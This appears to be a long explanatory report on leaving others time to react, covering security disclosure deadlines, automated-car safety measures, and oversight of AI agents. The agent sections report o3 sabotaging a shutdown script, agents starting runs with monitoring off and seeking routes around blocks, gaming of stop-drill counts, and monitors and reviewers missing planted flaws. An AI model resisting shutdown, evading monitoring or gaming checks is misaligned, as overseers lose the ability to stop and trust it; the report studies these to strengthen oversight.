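| 1% | 22% | 45% | 70% |
| 5% | 72% | 95% | 17% |

When attackers rarely find the same flaws, a short disclosure deadline does more harm than good unless nearly all maintainers meet it. If attackers find the flaws quickly, secrecy protects users so little that the deadline helps even if most maintainers miss it. The calculation leaves out the precautions users can take once they know about a flaw, and counting them would favour publishing sooner.

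A deadline is also useful only if it makes people work faster. A company can move engineers from other work to security, but a project with two volunteers may have nobody to move. In November, Anthropic knew of patches for only about one in eight of the flaws it had reported, which is a poor sign even though many of the reports were recent.

### Project Zero's deadlines

Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, is also moving to 30 days, but more gradually. In *Policy and Disclosure*, Silvanovich (2026) announced that the team would publish every flaw 90 days after reporting it. The period will fall to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and 30 days on 3 January 2028.

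Project Zero phased in the change after consulting the vendors it reports to most often. They worried that a sudden cut would expose unfixed flaws while they were still improving their processes. They also expected engineers to prioritize flaws with a deadline over more serious flaws without one, and thought vendors that could not meet the deadline might stop trying. These objections apply at least as strongly to volunteer maintainers, yet Anthropic gave them less than seven weeks' notice of its 30-day deadline.

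The two organisations also disagree about what should happen after a patch. Project Zero used to allow users an extra 30 days to install it, but Silvanovich argues that this delay now only creates a false sense of secrecy, because attackers can use AI to work out the flaw from the patch almost immediately. The Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits* (2026) gives some support for this, citing Anthropic's finding that Mythos Preview turned recently disclosed flaws in Firefox and Windows into working attacks within hours, for about $2,000 each.

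Suppose a maintainer patches a serious flaw on day 20. Anthropic would normally publish the full technical details on day 50 under its new policy, giving users 30 days to install the patch. Project Zero would publish them on day 30 under its eventual policy, giving users ten days. Anthropic's delay still helps against attackers who lack the money or skill to analyse a patch, but it gives users little protection from attackers who can analyse one.

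Some users cannot act quickly even after a patch appears. Stenberg describes a large US power company that found an outdated copy of curl's software library on its computers and asked his team to update it. His team couldn't, because another company had built that copy into one of its products. The power company had to find out which product contained the copy and wait for its maker to supply an update.

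Project Zero applies the same deadline at every level of severity, on the grounds that severity does not affect how likely attackers are to find a flaw. Anthropic allows 15 extra days for less serious flaws, which makes more sense for an overloaded maintainer who has to choose what to fix first. Both organisations publish actively exploited flaws after seven days.

Project Zero's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* leaves little room for negotiation, and the team has granted only five exceptions in 12 years. Silvanovich explains that the team now finds several flaws a week in software where it once found a few a year, so negotiating over each one is becoming unmanageable. Anthropic may face the same problem, since its promise depends on talking to maintainers and it has already sent reports to 680 projects.

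### Patches or more time?

Supplying a patch with each report can reduce the time maintainers need without leaving users exposed for longer. Suppose 15 reports arrive together and each takes eight hours, including four to write and test a patch. A maintainer with 20 hours a week for security needs six weeks, so she would miss a 30-day deadline but meet it with Anthropic's 14-day extension. If the reports include patches that take her an hour each to check, she finishes in under four weeks and needs no extension.

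The difference is larger when the reports keep coming. With 15 new reports every month, she has 120 hours of work and about 87 hours to do it in, so her backlog grows however long the deadline is. If the reports came with patches, the work would fall to 75 hours a month, and she could keep up.

How much time a patch saves the maintainer depends on how good it is. Anthropic includes a "candidate patch" when it has one and offers to help the maintainer make it fit for release. If the patch breaks another feature, repairing it may take the maintainer longer than writing her own. Walton argues that a project relying on AI for this kind of work needs a very good set of automated tests, which smaller projects may lack. Even with a good patch, the maintainer still has to do the other work Stenberg lists, including checking the claim, writing the advisory and corresponding with the researcher.

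Some evidence suggests that writing the patch is not the main obstacle. In the three weeks after Anthropic released a security tool for businesses, its customers used Claude to patch over 2,100 flaws. Anthropic says this was faster than in open-source projects largely because the businesses were fixing their own code and didn't have to go through volunteers or a disclosure process.

More people could therefore help as much as better patches. Stenberg wants companies that use curl to pay for more developers. *Policy Pulse* (2026) reported in July that around 20 organisations, including Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, have founded Akrites, a shared security team for critical open-source projects. Anthropic is also giving $35 million in credits for patching and other open-source security work, according to TNW (2026). Credits can pay for AI tools, but a project still needs someone who knows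 the code well enough to accept a patch.

Holding back reports slows their flow to maintainers, but it also leaves users exposed to flaws that nobody is fixing. A long delay is therefore hard to justify unless the discloser uses the time to make the reports quicker to handle. By November, Anthropic had confirmed up to about 4,100 flaws that it had not yet reported. It could prepare and test patches for them before reporting them, starting with the most serious.

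## Measuring the time an action leaves

Unlike time to collision, some measures show what either road user could still do to avoid a crash. *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (Westhofen, Neurohr and colleagues, 2022) defines more than two dozen measures of danger in traffic and compares their uses for automated cars.

### Time to react and required deceleration

"Time to react" is the latest moment at which a driver could still avoid a collision. To find it, an analyst lists the manoeuvres the driver might use, such as braking, steering or accelerating away, works out the latest moment at which each would still prevent the collision, and takes the latest of these.

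Suppose a driver is 2.5 seconds from hitting a slower car ahead. Her brakes can slow her car by 5 m/s every second. She could also avoid the collision by moving 2 m sideways, which takes 0.9 seconds at a sideways acceleration of 5 m/s².

| Closing speed | Gap | Latest start of braking | Latest start of steering | Time to react |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 12.5 m | 2.0 s | 1.6 s | 2.0 s |
| 10 m/s | 25 m | 1.5 s | 1.6 s | 1.6 s |
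| 20 m/s | 50 m | 0.5 s | 1.6 s | 1.6 s |

Time to collision is the same in every row, but the best manoeuvre changes. At high closing speeds, the driver can wait much longer to steer than to brake, as long as the next lane is free. In the last row, an automated car pulling alongside her would block that lane and cut her time to react from 1.6 seconds to 0.5, without changing her time to collision.

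The reaction margin is the time an action leaves her minus the time she needs to notice and decide. If she needs 1.5 seconds, her margin is 0.1 seconds without the car alongside and minus one second with it. The result depends heavily on which manoeuvres are listed, and Westhofen and colleagues leave that choice to the analyst. An analyst who includes a swerve that only a skilled driver would attempt will overestimate how much time most people have.

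Required deceleration measures how hard a driver would have to brake. If the car ahead holds its speed:

required deceleration = closing speed² ÷ (2 × gap)

At a closing speed of 10 m/s and a gap of 25 m, the driver must brake at 2 m/s², which is gentle. If she starts a second later, the gap is 15 m and she needs 3.3 m/s². After 1.5 seconds she needs 5 m/s², and after two seconds 10 m/s², more than most cars can manage. Required deceleration shows both the deadline and how unpleasant the response becomes before it, while time to react gives only the deadline.

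The "brake threat number" is the deceleration needed to avoid a crash divided by the most the car can achieve. If it is above one, braking alone cannot prevent the crash. After a one-second delay, the number is 0.67 if the car can brake at up to 5 m/s², and 1.3 if a wet road halves that limit.

### Reachable sets

All these figures depend on a prediction of what the other vehicle will do. A reachable set replaces that single prediction with every position and speed a road user could have at a given future moment, starting from its present state. *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment* (2022) distinguishes forward sets, which contain every state a vehicle could reach, from backward sets, which contain every earlier state that could lead to a given outcome. If the outcome is a crash, one version of the backward set contains the states in which no braking or steering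 can prevent it. A driver who will enter that set before she can respond has a negative reaction margin.

Westhofen and colleagues describe a "worst time to collision" based on the same idea, defined as the shortest time to collision over all the paths the two vehicles could take. In a simplified version, the car behind holds its speed and the car ahead may brake at up to 8 m/s². Two cars driving 25 m apart at the same speed then have a worst time to collision of 2.5 seconds, so this measure detects close following that ordinary time to collision misses.

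*Road to safe autonomy with data and formal reasoning* (2017) applies reachable sets to emergency braking by three cars in a row. The researchers fixed the starting speeds and braking, but entered the gaps and reaction times as ranges. Their software checked whether any combination would bring two cars within 2 m of each other. In one unsafe case, it calculated a worst possible collision speed of 9 m/s. Using a range of reaction times helps when designing around other people's reactions, because one calculation covers both quick and slow drivers.

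The drawback is that reachable sets grow quickly. If a car on a motorway may brake at 8 m/s² or accelerate at 3 m/s², its possible positions span 5.5 m after one second and about 50 m after three. A car whose planner avoided every position that any nearby car could reach would hardly move. Software also tends to make the sets slightly too large to avoid leaving anything out, and *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) notes that a safe situation can be labelled unsafe as a result.

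Designers can choose to look only a few seconds ahead or to assume that other road users obey traffic law. *Comprehensive Reactive Safety* (2022) points out that, under the second option, a car that avoids only the positions others could lawfully reach may still be in a collision, though it would not be at fault.

### How often other drivers hit automated cars from behind

Few operators publish how hard other drivers must brake around their cars, so the best public evidence comes from crashes. Rear-end collisions are the most relevant, because the driver behind ran out of time to stop. Favarò and colleagues found in 2017 that in most early crashes reported by companies testing automated cars in California, another driver had hit the automated car from behind.

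Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers in the same areas between 2021 and 2024. Companies must report even trivial contacts to the US government, while people often don't report theirs to the police. The researchers therefore read the reports and kept only crashes that a reasonable person might have reported to the police. These are the rates per million miles for collisions between two vehicles:

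| | Waymo | Human drivers | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit from behind | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.60 (0.35–1.03) |
| Hit the vehicle ahead | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.09 (0.02–0.37) |

Human drivers hit the vehicle ahead and are hit from behind at equal rates because each such crash involves one striking vehicle and one struck vehicle. Waymo's cars almost never ran into the vehicle ahead. Other drivers hit them from behind 40 per cent less often than they hit cars driven by people, but this estimate is based on 13 crashes in about 50 million miles, and its interval includes no difference. Hits from behind still made up 20 per cent of Waymo's crashes, compared with 11 per cent for human drivers, because the gap between Waymo's rate and the human rate was larger for other crashes.

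Waymo has since published figures for 271 million driverless miles, up to June 2026. Its cars were in 88 rear-end crashes with injuries, 48 per cent fewer than the 169 estimated for human drivers. The reduction was larger for collisions at intersections (96 per cent) and for injury crashes overall (82 per cent).

Waymo's published totals do not show which car hit the other, but the earlier study allows a rough estimate. If Waymo's cars were hit from behind in 13 of every 15 of the 88 crashes, that happened about 76 times, compared with about 85 for half of the human figure. On this estimate, nearly all of the improvement comes from Waymo's cars hitting others less often, and the difference in how often they were hit could be chance. The comparison may be unfair to Waymo, which must report every alleged injury. The human figure includes a general correction for unreported injuries, but people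 may be especially likely not to report a sore neck after a slow collision.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) covers all US operators from 2021 to 2024 and does not need mileage data. In the more serious rear-end crashes, automated cars hit another vehicle about 12 times for every 100 times another driver hit them. For human drivers, the two numbers are equal.

Jang's method uses the number of times others hit a car as a stand-in for how much it drives. If automated cars brake abruptly and so get hit more often, the ratio makes them look better than they are. Jang checked for this bias by comparing how many cars were stationary when hit, and found that 52 per cent of the automated cars were, compared with 65 per cent of the human-driven ones. He concludes that the data show no such bias. But a car that brakes abruptly may still be moving when the driver behind hits it, so the lower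 figure does not rule out abrupt braking.

### US investigations of unexpected braking

The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), has examined several systems that braked without apparent need. In February 2022 it opened an investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system after 354 complaints in nine months about sudden braking, often at motorway speeds. It knew of no crashes or injuries at the time.

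In December 2022, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began investigating Cruise, then General Motors' driverless-taxi company. In three crashes, a Cruise car had braked because another road user was approaching quickly from behind, and that road user then hit it. The braking took away the time the other person had left to react. Cruise recalled 1,194 vehicles in August 2024 to change their software. NHTSA also investigated Zoox, Amazon's driverless-taxi company, in May 2024, after two motorcyclists ran into the back of Zoox test vehicles that had braked suddenly. Zoox later recalled 258 vehicles.

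These cases establish that automated cars have given drivers behind them too little time to react, but not how often this happens. Investigators start from complaints and crashes, so they miss drivers who braked hard, avoided a collision and didn't report it.

### Why fault and crash counts miss the margin

A crash needs both a dangerous situation and a person who fails to deal with it:

expected crashes = number of dangerous situations × share in which the other person responds too late

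One crash a year could come from 1,000 sudden stops that one driver in 1,000 handles badly, or from ten that one driver in ten handles badly. Engineers would need to fix different things in each case.

Fault is no better a guide, because the driver behind usually takes the blame for a rear-end crash, even if the car ahead stopped for a shadow. Teoh and colleagues judged separately which vehicle hit the other and which one mainly caused the crash. In the 53 rear-end crashes across all operators, automated cars hit the vehicle ahead in about 6 per cent (roughly three) but were probably the main cause in 13 per cent (roughly seven). In at least four crashes, then, the automated car was probably the main cause even though it was hit from behind.

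Those judgements rest on reports that the operators write. Jang used a language model to identify, from the same kind of report, which vehicle hit the other. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact indicated that the automated car hit the other vehicle, but the model gave that answer in only seven, even though its instructions were to ignore blame and consider only the contact.

Waymo's comparison of its crashes with those of human drivers misses some of the reactions its cars cause in other drivers. It leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo car, because police records of human crashes also leave out vehicles that nothing touched. This makes the comparison fair, but it excludes a crash in which a driver swerves around a stopped Waymo car and hits a lorry.

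### Do near misses predict crashes?

Near misses are far more common than crashes, so they could reveal a problem sooner. At the rate in Waymo's figures, a fleet would drive about three million miles for each rear-end crash with an injury. Near misses are useful only if they rise and fall with crashes, and researchers have tested this in two main ways.

A US study fitted instruments to about 100 cars for a year and recorded 69 crashes and 761 near-crashes. Guo and colleagues (2010) found that the frequencies of the two were strongly related. But when they used near-crashes to estimate how much a factor such as distraction raises crash risk, the estimates tended to be too low. One likely reason is that a near-crash requires somebody to react in time. Distracted drivers often don't, so more of their dangerous situations end in crashes.

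The other approach is to watch places. Songchitruksa and Tarko (2006) filmed 12 intersections for eight hours each. When two vehicles' paths crossed, they measured the time between the first vehicle leaving the crossing point and the second arriving there. A time of zero would be a collision. They fitted a statistical distribution to the shortest times, extended it to zero to predict the number of crashes, and compared the predictions with crash records. At seven of the intersections, the prediction fell within the range the records supported. Their simulations suggested that three to six weeks of filming would give estimates about as precise as four years of crash records.

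This evidence is encouraging but limited. Five of the 12 predictions missed, and busy intersections have more near misses and more crashes, so any measure of near misses would agree with crash counts to some extent. Both studies also concern people. An automated car that responds in a third of a second can follow closely with less risk than a person could, so its near misses with the car ahead may predict fewer crashes. Its near misses with the driver behind still depend on human reactions, and a developer who combines the two kinds will get a misleading average.

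Westhofen and colleagues explain that time to collision is a good measure when one car follows another, but is often infinite at intersections, because two cars rarely head for the same point at exactly the same moment. They recommend using several measures together.

### Estimating an induced response by simulation

A simulation can estimate what would have happened if one party had behaved differently. Waymo tested its car's reactions this way by reconstructing fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and putting its software in the place of each driver in turn. The simulated car avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the conflict, and 82 per cent of crashes when it replaced the driver who had to respond.

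To estimate an induced response, the developer reverses the roles. The procedure takes a recorded event, changes what the automated car did, and simulates the person nearby:

1. Reconstruct the speeds, gaps and road conditions from the car's sensors.
2. Simulate the driver behind many times, drawing her response time from a realistic distribution.
3. Repeat this with the automated car braking more gently, or not at all.
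4. Compare how hard she has to brake and how often she crashes.

Suppose an automated car travelling at 20 m/s brakes to a stop at 4 m/s² while another car follows 20 m behind at the same speed. To avoid a crash, the driver behind must brake at 4 m/s² if she responds in one second, or at 5 m/s² if she takes 1.5 seconds. If her brakes can deliver 6 m/s², she crashes if she takes longer than about 1.8 seconds. With a median response time of 1.2 seconds and the spread assumed earlier for drivers, about 15 per cent of drivers would crash. If the automated car brakes at 2 m/s² instead, she has about 3.7 seconds to respond, and 0.3 per cent of drivers would crash.

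A single event in which nobody was hurt is enough for the developer to estimate how much braking the car induced in the driver behind. If the car had no reason to stop, it induced all of that braking. If it was stopping for a red light, the driver behind would have had to slow anyway, so the car induced only the extra braking.

The weakness of this method is that the simulated driver may react differently from a real one. A real driver might have seen the red light herself, been looking at her phone, or kept a longer gap because she distrusted driverless cars. The cars' rear sensors already record how drivers behind them brake, so developers can check the model's predictions against that data.

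### Stop drills for AI agents

An AI agent can keep acting for some time after a person tells it to stop. A stop drill measures this directly. The operator sends a stop request at a random moment during realistic work and counts the consequential actions that the agent completes afterwards. An action is consequential if it changes something outside the agent's own workspace, for example by deleting data, sending a message or spending money. The operator has to list the actions that count before the drill.

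actions after the request = actions per minute × minutes until the stop takes effect + actions already scheduled

Suppose 20 agents each take a consequential action every two minutes, for a combined rate of ten a minute. If a stop command takes three minutes to reach them, they complete 30 more actions. If they have also scheduled five jobs on other computers that nobody cancels, the total is 35. A good drill therefore runs until no more actions occur, and records how many of the late ones people could undo.

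The drill shows whether a delay came from deciding to stop a run or from the mechanism that stops it. In the OpenAI incident described earlier, 2.5 hours passed between the start of a person's review and the end of the run. If a drill showed that the run could end within ten seconds of a request, then almost all of that time was spent deciding, and a faster stop button would not have helped.

A drill should also cover agents that the operator may have lost track of. Pistillo and colleagues report that OpenAI's agents have started other runs with monitoring switched off. A stop request sent only to known agents would miss those runs. They also note that blocking software usually stops only the specific action, so the agent can keep looking for another way.

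Stop drills in this form are only a proposal, and no AI company appears to have published a count of this kind. The closest published results are about whether models comply at all. In 2025, Palisade Research gave models a series of maths problems and warned them that a script would shut the computer down partway through. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the script in 7 of 100 runs when it was told to allow the shutdown, and in 79 of 100 without that instruction. Those experiments tested a few older models in an artificial setting, and they did not measure how much a compliant agent does before it stops.

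### Seeded flaws

A seeded-flaw test measures whether reviewers notice mistakes. Testers secretly add known flaws to the work that reviewers check, then count how many the reviewers miss. A flaw might be a change that gives an outsider access to a system. Pistillo and colleagues propose that AI companies report the share of flaws that both the automatic monitors and the human reviewers miss.

Other fields already mix test cases into real work. The US Transportation Security Administration adds images of weapons to the live X-ray pictures that airport screeners check. US clinical laboratories must analyse test samples, whose correct results they aren't told, alongside patients' samples.

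Researchers have tried only part of the test for AI agents. Apollo Research inserted failures of varying severity into records of real agents' work to see which ones the automatic reviewers in Anthropic's and OpenAI's coding tools would miss. Pistillo and colleagues, who work at Apollo, say nobody has run, or at least publicly shared, a comparable test of the human reviewers behind such tools.

A single miss rate would not reveal much about those reviewers, because people at Anthropic read only about one in 2,000 of the transcripts that its monitors flag. If the company hid 100 flaws among its agents' ordinary work, the reviewers might never see any of them, and the miss rate would measure the monitors and filters instead. To test the reviewers, the company also has to put flaws directly into their queue.

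Catching a flaw helps only if it happens in time. Suppose reviewers receive 50 planted flaws and find 40, but find 15 of those after the change has taken effect. They missed 20 per cent of the flaws altogether and failed to catch half in time. Pistillo and colleagues treat detection and response time as separate measures. An evaluation could combine them by recording whether somebody acted on each planted flaw before the point of no return.

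A small test gives only a rough estimate of how often reviewers miss flaws. If they miss 10 of 50 planted flaws, their true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 10 to 34 per cent. Planting more flaws would narrow the range, but each one takes up review time, and someone must make sure it cannot do damage if everybody misses it.

Pistillo and colleagues warn that such tests probably overstate how much reviewers catch, because both people and AI models behave differently when they suspect a test. Planting flaws often adds to the overstatement, even if reviewers can't tell which flaws are planted. In an experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), people searching images for an object missed 7 per cent of the objects when half the images contained one, but 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did. Reviewers who find a planted flaw every day may therefore be more alert than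 colleagues who find a real one every few months. A company can reduce this difference by planting flaws rarely, but it then waits longer for a result.

### How a good score can mislead

A low average can hide a few very bad cases. Suppose one fleet's lane changes always make the driver behind brake at 1.5 m/s². Another fleet's lane changes require braking at 1 m/s² in 99 cases out of 100 and at 7 m/s² in the remaining one. The second fleet has the lower average, about 1.1 m/s², but forces a driver into an emergency stop once in every 100 lane changes. Developers should report how often the required response exceeds what an ordinary driver can manage, along with the worst cases.

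Other people's skill can also make poor behaviour look safe. According to Waymo, automatic emergency braking cuts the number of crashes in which a car hits the one ahead by about half. As more drivers buy cars with this feature, they will hit automated cars less often, even if the automated cars brake just as abruptly. A developer that tracks only crashes would see an improvement and might credit its own software. Required deceleration would not change, because it describes the situation before anyone responds. Similarly, an agent can look safe because an unusually careful reviewer catches its mistakes, which may get through when she is away.

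Once a measure becomes a target, a system can meet it without leaving anyone more time. A car that must keep time to collision above 1.5 seconds can match another driver's speed and pull in 5 m ahead of her, where time to collision is infinite because the gap isn't closing. An agent scored on the number of actions it completes after a stop request can combine 1,000 deletions into a single command that counts as one action. Counting deleted files instead of commands would fix the agent's score, and checking worst-case time to collision as well would show that the car had pulled in too close. Evaluators can also keep some measures secret from developers, so that nobody can tune a system to them.

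## Training systems to leave others time

Developers who can measure reaction margins in a simulator can also train a system to leave larger ones. In reinforcement learning, a system tries many actions, receives a reward based on the results, and learns which actions bring higher rewards. If the reward depends only on the system's own progress, a lane change that leaves another driver half a second to react gets the same reward as one that leaves five seconds. Developers can subtract a penalty from the reward when the margin is too small, limit how often it may fall short, or add a separate check that blocks or delays actions that would leave too little time.

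### Penalties, constraints and checks

A penalty can take this form:

penalty = weight × max(0, target − margin)

The target is the smallest margin that incurs no penalty, so the system gains nothing by leaving a larger one. With a weight of 5 and a target of 1 second, the penalty is 3 points for a margin of 0.4 seconds and 7 points for a margin of minus 0.4 seconds.

The weight determines how much a car must gain before it will leave others too little time. If changing lanes now carries a 3-point penalty, a car that would gain 2 points will wait for a longer gap, but one that would gain 4 points by catching its exit will go. The formula also gives ten shortfalls of 0.1 seconds the same total penalty as one of a full second, which is much more likely to end in a crash. Squaring each shortfall makes the penalty for the single large one ten times the total for the ten small ones.

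With a constraint, the developer chooses how often the margin may fall short, say in 1 per cent of lane changes, and the training software finds the weight. Each shortfall now costs a fixed number of points, equal to the weight. After every batch of simulated lane changes, the software adjusts it:

new weight = max(0, old weight + step × (observed rate − allowed rate))

If the weight is 5, the step is 50 and 4 per cent of lane changes fell short, the new weight is 6.5. If only 0.5 per cent fall short in the next batch, the weight drops to 6.25. Ideally, the weight settles where the system just meets the limit.

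The developer no longer has to guess a penalty weight, but has to define the rate carefully. If the limit is 1 per cent of lane changes, a car could meet it by making 99 pointless lane changes on an empty road for every one that leaves another driver too little time, so it is safer to count such failures per kilometre. The permitted failures could also all affect motorcyclists, who are harder to detect than lorries. A separate limit for each group, with its own penalty weight, would prevent that.

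A trained system may still behave badly in a situation that was not in its training, so a separate check runs while the system is in use. The check estimates the margin each proposed action would leave, and blocks the action or holds it until others have had time to respond. *Generating Comfortable, Safe and Comprehensible Trajectories for Automated Vehicles in Mixed Traffic* (Naumann, Lauer and Stiller, 2018) adds such a check to a planner that assumes other drivers will cooperate. Running 100 times a second, the check recalculates the RSS safety distances, which allow for other people's reaction time, and overrides the planner when the actual distance is too short.

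The override is usually full braking, which protects the people ahead but may leave the driver behind too little time to react. A check meant to leave everyone enough time has to compare the possible overrides. If the check runs during training and blocked actions carry no penalty, the system can go on proposing reckless ones, and it will be dangerous whenever the check fails. Penalizing each blocked proposal discourages this.

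### Counting another driver's costs

Early research mostly counted the trouble a system causes others, not the time it leaves them. Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, added another driver's inconvenience to the costs that an automated car tries to minimise:

total cost = own cost + weight × max(0, other driver's cost − her cost in the alternative)

How well the human driver does depends partly on her speed, comfort and distance from other cars. The baseline is how well she could have done if the automated car had been absent, had done everything to help her, or had carried on as before. The choice of baseline matters when, for example, she wants to turn right into the automated car's path. If the baseline is an absent or helpful car, waiting leaves her worse off, so the automated car slows down for her. If the baseline is a car that carries on as before, she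 would have had to wait anyway, so the automated car goes first.

In simulated lane changes, raising the weight made the car leave longer gaps, until the driver behind could keep her speed. When she was driving faster, the car merged behind her instead. With a high enough weight, the car also reversed to block a third vehicle so that she could pass undisturbed. Sun and colleagues concede that this maneuver may not be practical on real roads.

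Sun and colleagues then examined 153 real lane changes on a Californian motorway, using 100 to learn the weights and 53 to test them. Including courtesy brought the simulated paths closer to the real ones and left longer gaps for the driver behind. Drivers therefore seem to give some thought to the trouble they cause others. But the researchers caution that a weight learned from human drivers may not be the one a self-driving car should use.

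The simulated driver also responds instantly to the car's planned movements for the next second. A real driver has to see the car move first, so a short gap is worse for her than calculated.

A later planner does allow for some delay in the other vehicle's response. In *IR-STP*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2023) let an automated car go ahead of another vehicle only if that vehicle could avoid a collision by braking within a set limit. They considered an immediate response unrealistic, so the car must also arrive first by a minimum time gap. With their main settings, this gap is one second plus the time the car takes to travel 3 m, or 1.6 seconds in total at 5 m/s.

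In 232 simulated scenarios, the planner travelled 51.6 m on average, compared with 47.9 m for one that merely avoided other vehicles' predicted paths. But it made nearby vehicles brake about 8 per cent more, on a score based on the square of their deceleration. In a smaller set of 76 scenarios, Chen and colleagues varied the fixed part of the time gap:

| Time gap | Average distance travelled | Others' braking score | Collisions |
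|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 s | 47.0 m | 0.730 | 6 |
| 1 s | 44.9 m | 0.646 | 2 |
| 2 s | 43.7 m | 0.646 | 4 |
| 6 s | 41.8 m | 0.600 | 3 |

Going from the shortest gap to the longest reduced the distance the car travelled by 11 per cent and others' braking by 18 per cent. The collision counts are too small to compare closely, and they exclude hits from behind, which stayed at three or four throughout.

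One setting undermines the limit on braking. The planner assumes almost no braking by the other vehicle when it decides to go first, but afterwards it assumes the other vehicle can brake at up to 15 m/s², nearly double what most cars can manage. The planner didn't need such a high figure, since a limit of 6 m/s² in a separate test left the distance and the other vehicles' braking almost unchanged.

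### Keeping other people's options open

Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021) looked for a more general way to make systems considerate. In *Be Considerate*, they gave a learning agent a share of another agent's reward, set by a "caring coefficient". Both agents have to build a box in a factory on a simulated grid, but there is only one key. Each agent loses a point per step, and the second loses 100 points if it never gets the key.

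| Caring coefficient | What the learning agent does | Its score | Other agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/90 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 |
| 1/90 to 1 | Returns the key on its way out | −25 | −33 |
| Above 1 | Lets the other agent use the key first | −33 | −25 |

The learning agent loses one point by returning the key and saves the other agent 90, so returning it is worthwhile once the coefficient exceeds 1/90. It loses eight more points by letting the other agent go first and saves that agent eight, so the coefficient must exceed one. As with the key, a very small weight on other people's time would be enough to correct an AI agent that locks a shared file and forgets to release it.

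In another version, the agent's reward reflects its effect on others only when it finishes its task, so it may avoid a penalty by never finishing. Alamdari and colleagues proved that the agent won't do this if every step reduces its reward, later rewards count as much as earlier ones, and it has a reliable way to finish. A developer can avoid the problem more simply by applying the penalty as soon as an action leaves too small a margin.

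The same researchers restated their approach in *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (2024). One version rewards an agent for ending in a state from which others can still start the tasks they may want to do. If "cancel the deletion" is such a task, people have to start it while there is still enough time to finish it. The formula therefore comes close to rewarding a reaction margin, but it has no term for how long people need to notice the deletion.

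A system may not know which tasks matter to others. In *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021) therefore rewarded a helper for increasing the variety of states another agent could reach. The helper learned to hold a door open and, in a game of tag, to protect the other agent from its pursuers. In tag it did better than helpers that received the other agent's own reward, perhaps because that reward gave them feedback only when the pursuers caught the agent.

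The method failed when the helper looked only a short way ahead. The other agent's goal was at the end of a corridor, where it would have few places to go next, so the helper blocked the entrance. Looking further ahead prevented this. A system that considers only the next few seconds would similarly do little to help a reviewer who needs ten minutes.

More recent work shows that helping one person can reduce what others are able to do. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) placed an assistant, its user and a bystander in 400 simulated layouts. They measured "empowerment", which is how strongly a person's actions influence what happens next. They trained some assistants to increase the user's empowerment and others to infer the user's goal and help with it. The table gives the share of layouts in which the bystander had less empowerment than with an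 assistant that moved at random.

| What the assistant can do | Trained on empowerment | Trained to infer goals |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box from a distance | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

Freezing the bystander literally takes away their time to respond. Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as noise and learned to remove them. The other assistant assumed the bystander would move about when it estimated the user's influence, so it had less to gain from freezing anyone.

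The researchers also tried rewarding an assistant equally for the user's and the bystander's influence. This increased the bystander's influence in 52 per cent of 106 layouts in which the original assistant had disempowered the bystander, and made no significant difference in the rest. But the user earned significantly less. The best weighting is unclear, and a real assistant may know little about what the bystanders can do.

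### Simulated people need realistic delays

A system trained beside people who respond instantly can learn to rely on instant responses. Suppose an automated car pulls in front of a driver who is closing at 8.3 m/s. If the simulated driver immediately brakes at 3 m/s², she needs 11.6 m to avoid a crash, so the car may learn that a 12 m gap is enough. A real driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react closes 12.5 m in that time and hits the car before she starts to brake.

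Giving every simulated driver a delay of 1.5 seconds leads to a similar mistake, because the car can learn to leave exactly that much time. With the distribution of response times used earlier, about 29 per cent of attentive drivers need longer. Developers should therefore draw each driver's delay from a realistic distribution that includes distracted people. The delay should also depend on the situation, since drivers respond later when a danger emerges slowly. The system must not have access to the delay in advance, or it will learn to leave quick drivers less time.

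Drivers who react very slowly matter most but rarely appear in simulations. If one driver in 1,000 takes longer than four seconds to react, 10,000 simulated lane changes will include about ten such drivers. Developers can simulate slow drivers more often and give each one less weight when calculating averages. They should also limit training against copies of the same system, because the copies all respond at machine speed.

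None of the experiments described above compared systems trained with fast and slow partners, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

### When AI agents should pause

An agent built on a language model usually learns to complete tasks, and pausing looks like a failure to make progress. OpenAI asks for a balance in its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI says it expects agents to fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling real-world side effects. In the October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) tells models to consider which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and to ask clarifying questions as appropriate. Neither passage sets a notice period, and asking the user a question doesn't give time to anyone else the action affects.

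An agent can be trained to stop at the points where people make choices. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) trained a coding assistant to write the predictable parts of a program and leave the rest to the programmer. They used a language model to estimate the probability of each successive piece of human-written code. The assistant learned to continue only while the probability of the whole continuation stayed above a threshold.

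Suppose the threshold is 1/16. If each piece has a probability of 0.9, the assistant learns to write 26 pieces before it stops. If the sixth piece instead has a probability of only 0.05, because the programmer could plausibly do many things there, the assistant stops after five.

In a study, 18 participants preferred this assistant to a comparison system 78 per cent of the time. They accepted its suggestions 31 per cent more often and later deleted less of what they had accepted. But predictability is a poor guide to harm. A command that deletes a folder can be the most predictable next step in a clean-up script, so the assistant would write it without stopping.

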